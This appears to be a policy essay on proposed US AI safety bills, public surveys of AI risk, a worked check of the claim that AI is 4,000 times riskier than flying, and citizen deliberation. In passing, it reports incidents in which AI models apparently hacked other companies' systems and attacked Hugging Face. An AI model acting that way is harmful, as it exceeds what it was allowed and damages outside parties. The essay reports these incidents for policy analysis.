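| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
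|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House | One Democratic senator | One Democrat in the House |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Main control | Binding safety standards, with power to block a release | Approval required before release | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

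The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, such as the attack on Hugging Face. It would also let the government require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and a set level of human oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that the government could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. They also report that the revised FRONTIER Act adds AI that improves itself as a new category of catastrophic risk.

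Congress's attitude to state laws has changed quickly. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that the bill would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for advanced models. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

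#### The fears behind the bills

The sponsors mention public concern, but they rely at least as much on incidents and expert warnings. In the announcement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs says Americans are "rightly concerned" and complains that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". Her co-sponsor Don Beyer cites recent incidents and a growing number of expert warnings. Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, opens *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) with the warnings of AI experts and industry executives.

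The bills match several things the public wants. Most Americans want independent safety standards and human control of AI, and 74 percent said in a September Quinnipiac University poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Putting government evaluators inside those companies would address that distrust most directly, but Dreksler and colleagues found that trust in governments is often not high either. Government evaluators also need skilled staff, whom AI companies can usually pay more. Outside auditors who depend on a company's fees have a reason to be lenient.

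Other proposals responded more bluntly to fear of AI that acts on its own. The Washington Examiner's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). A kill switch matches what people say they want better than a ban does, since describing an AI as autonomous didn't raise support for bans in the Corion experiments.

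The three main proposals would do little about emotion recognition or brain implants. They would cover AI companions only if those companions ran on some of the most advanced models. Americans who worry about AI's effect on their relationships or about merging with machines would have to rely mostly on state laws.

### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

None of these bills specifies how safe AI should be, but Australians were asked directly in a survey. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94 percent of 933 respondents expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Flying kills about 150 people a year worldwide, or one passenger in 30 million per flight. Drawing on expert assessments, Noetel puts the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, which he likens to five Dreamliner airliners crashing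 every day, and 30,000 times higher if AI experts are right.

Noetel's article gives the multiples without the full calculation, but expected deaths come close to both. He cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 to 12 percent. These match the figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters gave about 2 percent for a catastrophe, including 0.38 percent for extinction. That leaves 1.62 percent for catastrophes that some people survive. With 8 billion people and 75 years, and assuming that these lesser catastrophes kill exactly a tenth of humanity, the expected number of deaths a year is

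(0.0162 × 0.8 billion + 0.0038 × 8 billion) / 75 ≈ 578,000.

A toll of 578,000 deaths a year is about 3,900 times aviation's 150. It also fits the airliner comparison, at about 320 deaths in each of five daily crashes. The tournament's AI specialists gave a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe, including 3 percent for extinction, which implies a toll about 28,000 times aviation's.

About 70 percent of the lower total comes from the extinction estimate, which nobody can check. The result varies enormously with the choice of forecasters or measure. For the two groups from the 2023 study, the table counts every existential catastrophe as extinction, which overstates the deaths if some of those catastrophes would leave survivors.

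| Assumption | Expected deaths compared with aviation |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 3,900 times |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 28,000 times |
| Skeptical group, 2023 | 850 times |
| Concerned group, 2023 | 140,000 times |
| Superforecasters, but per use of AI instead of per year | 50 times |

The last row assumes that a billion people use AI once a day and compares the risk per use with the risk per flight. As with coal mining, the choice of measure makes a large difference. Risk per use is a poor measure because a catastrophe would also kill people who had never used AI. The yearly total also has a weakness, because it treats a small chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a steady number of deaths each year, even though the forecasters think such a catastrophe probably won't happen.

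The gap is hard to remove entirely. Expected deaths from extinction alone would match aviation's only if the chance of extinction by 2100 were about 1 in 700,000. None of the expert groups in the table gave an estimate close to that low. But the public's median estimate was below one in a million, which would meet the standard, when people saw the odds of familiar rare events before answering. Whether AI meets the standard by the public's estimates therefore depends on how researchers ask the question.

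Aviation is also an unusually demanding standard. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, 8,000 times as many as flying does, yet most people still drive. Survey respondents give up nothing by agreeing that AI should be as safe as a plane, and many may have been thinking of a faulty product rather than a global catastrophe.

Noetel's questions about trade-offs are more informative. Eighty percent of respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut catastrophic risk from 5 to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even 50 years. Half wouldn't accept a 1 percent risk in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. These answers suggest a strong preference for caution, but no real delay comes with a guaranteed reduction in risk. Even a 0.5 percent chance of a tenth of humanity dying would mean about 350 times as many expected deaths as aviation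 causes in a year, so people who demand the aviation standard in one question may accept much more risk in another.

The survey is relevant to a policy dispute in Australia, where the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, has called AI-specific regulation a "last resort". When asked to choose, 74 percent of respondents said they worried more about the government regulating AI too little, and 26 percent about it regulating too much. Only 23 percent trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. A regulator could respond to that distrust by, for example, requiring independent testing, without accepting that AI is 4,000 times riskier than flying.

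### Asking people after they have learned more

Survey answers are quick reactions, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that surveys are a limited way for people to take part in decisions. Deliberative forums give people more time. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A citizens' assembly or jury works similarly, but its members usually write recommendations.

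Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a poll of this kind on AI chatbots for Meta in 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. On the whole, participants became more positive about AI's effects and wanted users to know when they were dealing with a machine. Meta paid for the poll and helped choose its subject, so the result doesn't show what participants would have said about a question the company preferred to avoid.

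*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two British citizens' juries, each with 18 people who met for five days. The jurors compared AI systems that were more accurate with ones that could better explain their decisions. They favored accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. This suggests that many people will give up explanations to gain accuracy in medical care, but less readily in hiring or criminal justice. Regulators could use that distinction when deciding which systems must explain their decisions.

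In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, brought together 50 people to discuss biometric technology such as face recognition. After learning more about the technology, they didn't choose to leave it to the experts, and their recommendations included stronger laws and an independent oversight body.

Kahan's nanotechnology experiment gives a reason to fear that more information would only divide people, but his participants read it alone. In 2019 more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other contentious subjects. Fishkin and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, found that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals where they had been furthest apart. Nobody knows whether the same would happen with AI, and the effects of a weekend of moderated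 discussion may fade once participants go home.

Forums also have a weak claim to speak for the public. A few dozen people who have spent days with experts no longer think like the voters they represent, and whoever chooses the experts and writes the briefing can influence the result. Forums work better when they advise elected lawmakers than when they replace them. In Texas in the late 1990s, electricity companies held deliberative polls in which the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent on average. The polls are often credited with helping the state pass a renewable energy requirement in 1999.

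Experts can help by publishing their reasoning along with their ratings. Saeri and colleagues already collected anonymous reasons from their specialists. A regulator considering AI in hiring could publish how often the system wrongly rejects people, which groups it rejects most, how sure the experts are and where they disagree. Elected politicians could then decide how much unfairness is too much, and voters could see who had made that decision.

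In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the US National Research Council went further and recommended involving the people affected before the analysis begins, so that they help decide what to measure. If the EPA's professionals had done this in 1986, residents near waste dumps might have asked them to assess who bore each risk as well as how large it was.

### Whether public concern changes votes or laws

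Broad support often fails to produce a law. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to US policy. Even when about 80 percent of the public favored a change, the government adopted it only about 43 percent of the time. They found that average citizens had almost no influence once the preferences of the wealthy and of interest groups were taken into account. Critics reply that the rich and the middle class agree on most issues, which makes their influence hard to separate. Whichever group has more influence, broad support for independent AI safety standards doesn't make a law likely.

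Congress's record in 2026 is consistent with this. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation. That same week, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

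The Argument's poll found that AI is also a low priority for most voters, so a politician who ignores fear of AI may lose few votes. Concern could still matter in close races. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that 65 percent of swing voters believed AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers, though this doesn't show that they would choose a candidate because of those warnings.

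Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that aimed to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder. In the quarter before the November 2026 elections, it reported no new donations, while groups that favor AI safety had become major funders, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Donors may have been reacting to voters' views, or they may have changed their own minds after the summer's incidents.

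The White House has also shifted its position. In September, Trump called the opposition to AI a "conspiracy", but by early December his administration had given leading AI developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Public concern may have contributed to this change, but so may the attack on Hugging Face and AI companies' own warnings, all within a few months.

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the act passed in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, a month before the last of Europe's delayed rules.
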